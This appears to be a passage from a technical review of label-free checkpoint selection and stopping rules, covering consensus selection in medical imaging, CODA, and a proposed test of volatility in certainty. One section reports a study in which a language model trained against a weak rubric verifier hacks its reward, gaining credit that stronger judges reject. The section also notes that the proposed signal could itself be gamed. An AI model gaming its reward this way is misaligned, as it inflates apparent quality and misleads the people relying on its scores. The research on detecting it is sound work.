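Most validators score each checkpoint separately, but a developer with many candidates can also compare their predictions. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, use this to choose among algorithms, settings and checkpoints together:

1. Use each of several validators to find the top-scoring checkpoint for each algorithm.
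2. Average the class probabilities of all these checkpoints for each target image, and take the most probable class as the reference answer.
3. Select the checkpoint from the full pool that agrees most with the reference answers, averaging agreement over the classes so that a common class does not dominate.

They tested the method on five shifts between sets of brain scans and two between sets of chest X-rays. The networks had to recognise Alzheimer's disease or pneumonia. The selected checkpoints had an average accuracy of 84.5 per cent, compared with 81.5 per cent for the best single validator, DEV-N, and 90.8 per cent for the best available checkpoint. DEV-N uses labelled source images and gives more weight to those that resemble the target.

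About half of the three-point gain came from consensus alone. When Xiong and colleagues built the reference from every checkpoint, without using validators, the result was 83.0 per cent. When they used each validator to choose from all the algorithms at once, it was 81.7 per cent. They suggest that a validator may be biased towards algorithms trained on an objective similar to its own score. If so, validators are unreliable for comparing candidates when some have been trained to optimise the validator's score. Choosing Tent models by entropy probably has the same problem.

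Like other agreement statistics, consensus rewards shared mistakes, but a few labels can reveal them. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduces CODA, a method that first uses the consensus of all the candidate models to estimate which classes each one tends to confuse. It then selects the example whose label should most reduce uncertainty about which model is best. A person labels that example, CODA updates its estimates, and the process repeats.

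Across 26 image and text tasks, CODA found a model within one point of the best using fewer than 25 labels in more than half of cases, and fewer than 100 in more than 80 per cent. Before any labelling, its estimates matched or beat earlier label-free methods on 20 of the tasks. It did badly on two tasks with unbalanced classes. In one of them, which involves judging whether sentences are grammatical, it eventually selected a model that gave the same answer every time. Kay and colleagues still consider existing label-free selection unreliable, and their results suggest that labelling a few dozen well-chosen examples can be a practical alternative.

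### Stopping rules for language models

Language models trained on their own agreement or confidence often improve and then collapse, so a reliable stopping rule would be valuable. Shafayat and colleagues saw this with Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). They propose stopping when accuracy peaks on a small labelled validation set, so the stopping rule needs labels even though the training doesn't.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) test a signal computed from a model's own probabilities. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric listing the points a good answer should contain, and another language model, the verifier, judged which points the answer covered. With a weak verifier, the reward rose sharply while scores from a panel of three stronger models levelled off. By the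 end of medical training, all three panel models rejected 65 per cent of the points for which the trained model had newly gained credit, up from 39 per cent at the start.

Their signal, the self-internalisation gap, compares how the model writes with and without the rubric in front of it:

1. Put the rubric in the prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token of each answer, with the rubric in the prompt.
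3. Compute it again for the same answers with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the value in step 2 from the value in step 3, and average over all the answers.

If an answer averages −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the model, given only the question, writes more as it would with the rubric. The training checkpoint to keep is the one with the gap closest to zero.

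In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 training steps of the score's own peak. The training reward was highest at or near the end of every run, so it did not reveal the decline with the weak verifier. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with that verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

The self-internalisation gap needs no judge, but it needs a rubric for each question, and a rubric contains information about the right answer. Confidence and majority-vote methods that have only unlabelled problems therefore cannot use it. The gap worked as a signal in runs that did not optimise it, but this does not support using it as a reward, because a model could bring the gap to zero by ignoring the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues located each peak after the run had finished, whereas a live rule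 would also have to distinguish a temporary dip from a real decline.

Model Collapse Step, a measure that He and colleagues introduced in 2026, is the step at which the rewards from label-free training have almost stopped matching the known correct answers. Finding this step requires labels, so the measure is not a label-free stopping rule, even though the training itself uses no labels. He and colleagues use it to compare models, not to decide when to end a run.

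One kind of collapse would be easy to detect without labels, by counting the distinct final answers across the dataset. That number falls sharply if a model starts answering "0" to unrelated problems. But this check would miss a model that becomes confident in a different wrong answer to each problem, and it might detect a collapse only after accuracy has fallen.

### How to test volatility in certainty as a stopping rule

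Hemmati and colleagues proposed volatility in certainty (VC) as a stopping criterion but did not test it. The validator studies suggest how to do so:

1. **Separate the data.** Use labelled source images for training and validation, unlabelled target images for computing VC, and different, labelled target images for measuring accuracy. Keep the number of images used for VC fixed, because VC depends on it.
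2. **Choose several kinds of shift.** Include corruptions, newly collected images and subgroups affected by a misleading cue. Some runs should reach their best target accuracy well before the end, since almost any rule looks good when late checkpoints are equally accurate.
3. **Fix the rule in advance.** Use some of the shifts to set the smoothing and patience, then test the rule on the others without changing it. Consider only checkpoints whose source accuracy is close to the best, because a network that has learned nothing can also have a low VC.
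4. **Test selection and stopping separately.** First choose the checkpoint with the lowest VC from each complete run. Then apply the rule during training, where a temporary rise in VC could end a run too early.
5. **Compare it with simpler choices.** These should include the final checkpoint, source validation accuracy, average margin, average entropy, the nuclear norm and accuracy on 25 to 100 labelled target images. Repeat the comparison without label smoothing, which may strengthen the link between VC and confidence.
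6. **Measure the accuracy lost.** For each run, subtract the chosen checkpoint's target accuracy from that of the best checkpoint. Report the average loss, the worst loss and how often VC does worse than source accuracy.

The accuracy of the selected checkpoint matters more than the correlation. If the best checkpoint has an accuracy of 80 per cent, selecting by source accuracy gives one with 78 per cent and selecting by VC gives one with 77 per cent, then VC is the worse selection rule, however closely it followed accuracy over the whole run.

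The test also needs enough runs to detect a small benefit. Suppose the difference in loss between VC and source accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs. With 36 independent runs, the standard error is 0.25 points, so an average advantage of half a point would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. Runs that share a dataset are not fully independent, so a convincing test would need more datasets as well as more random seeds.
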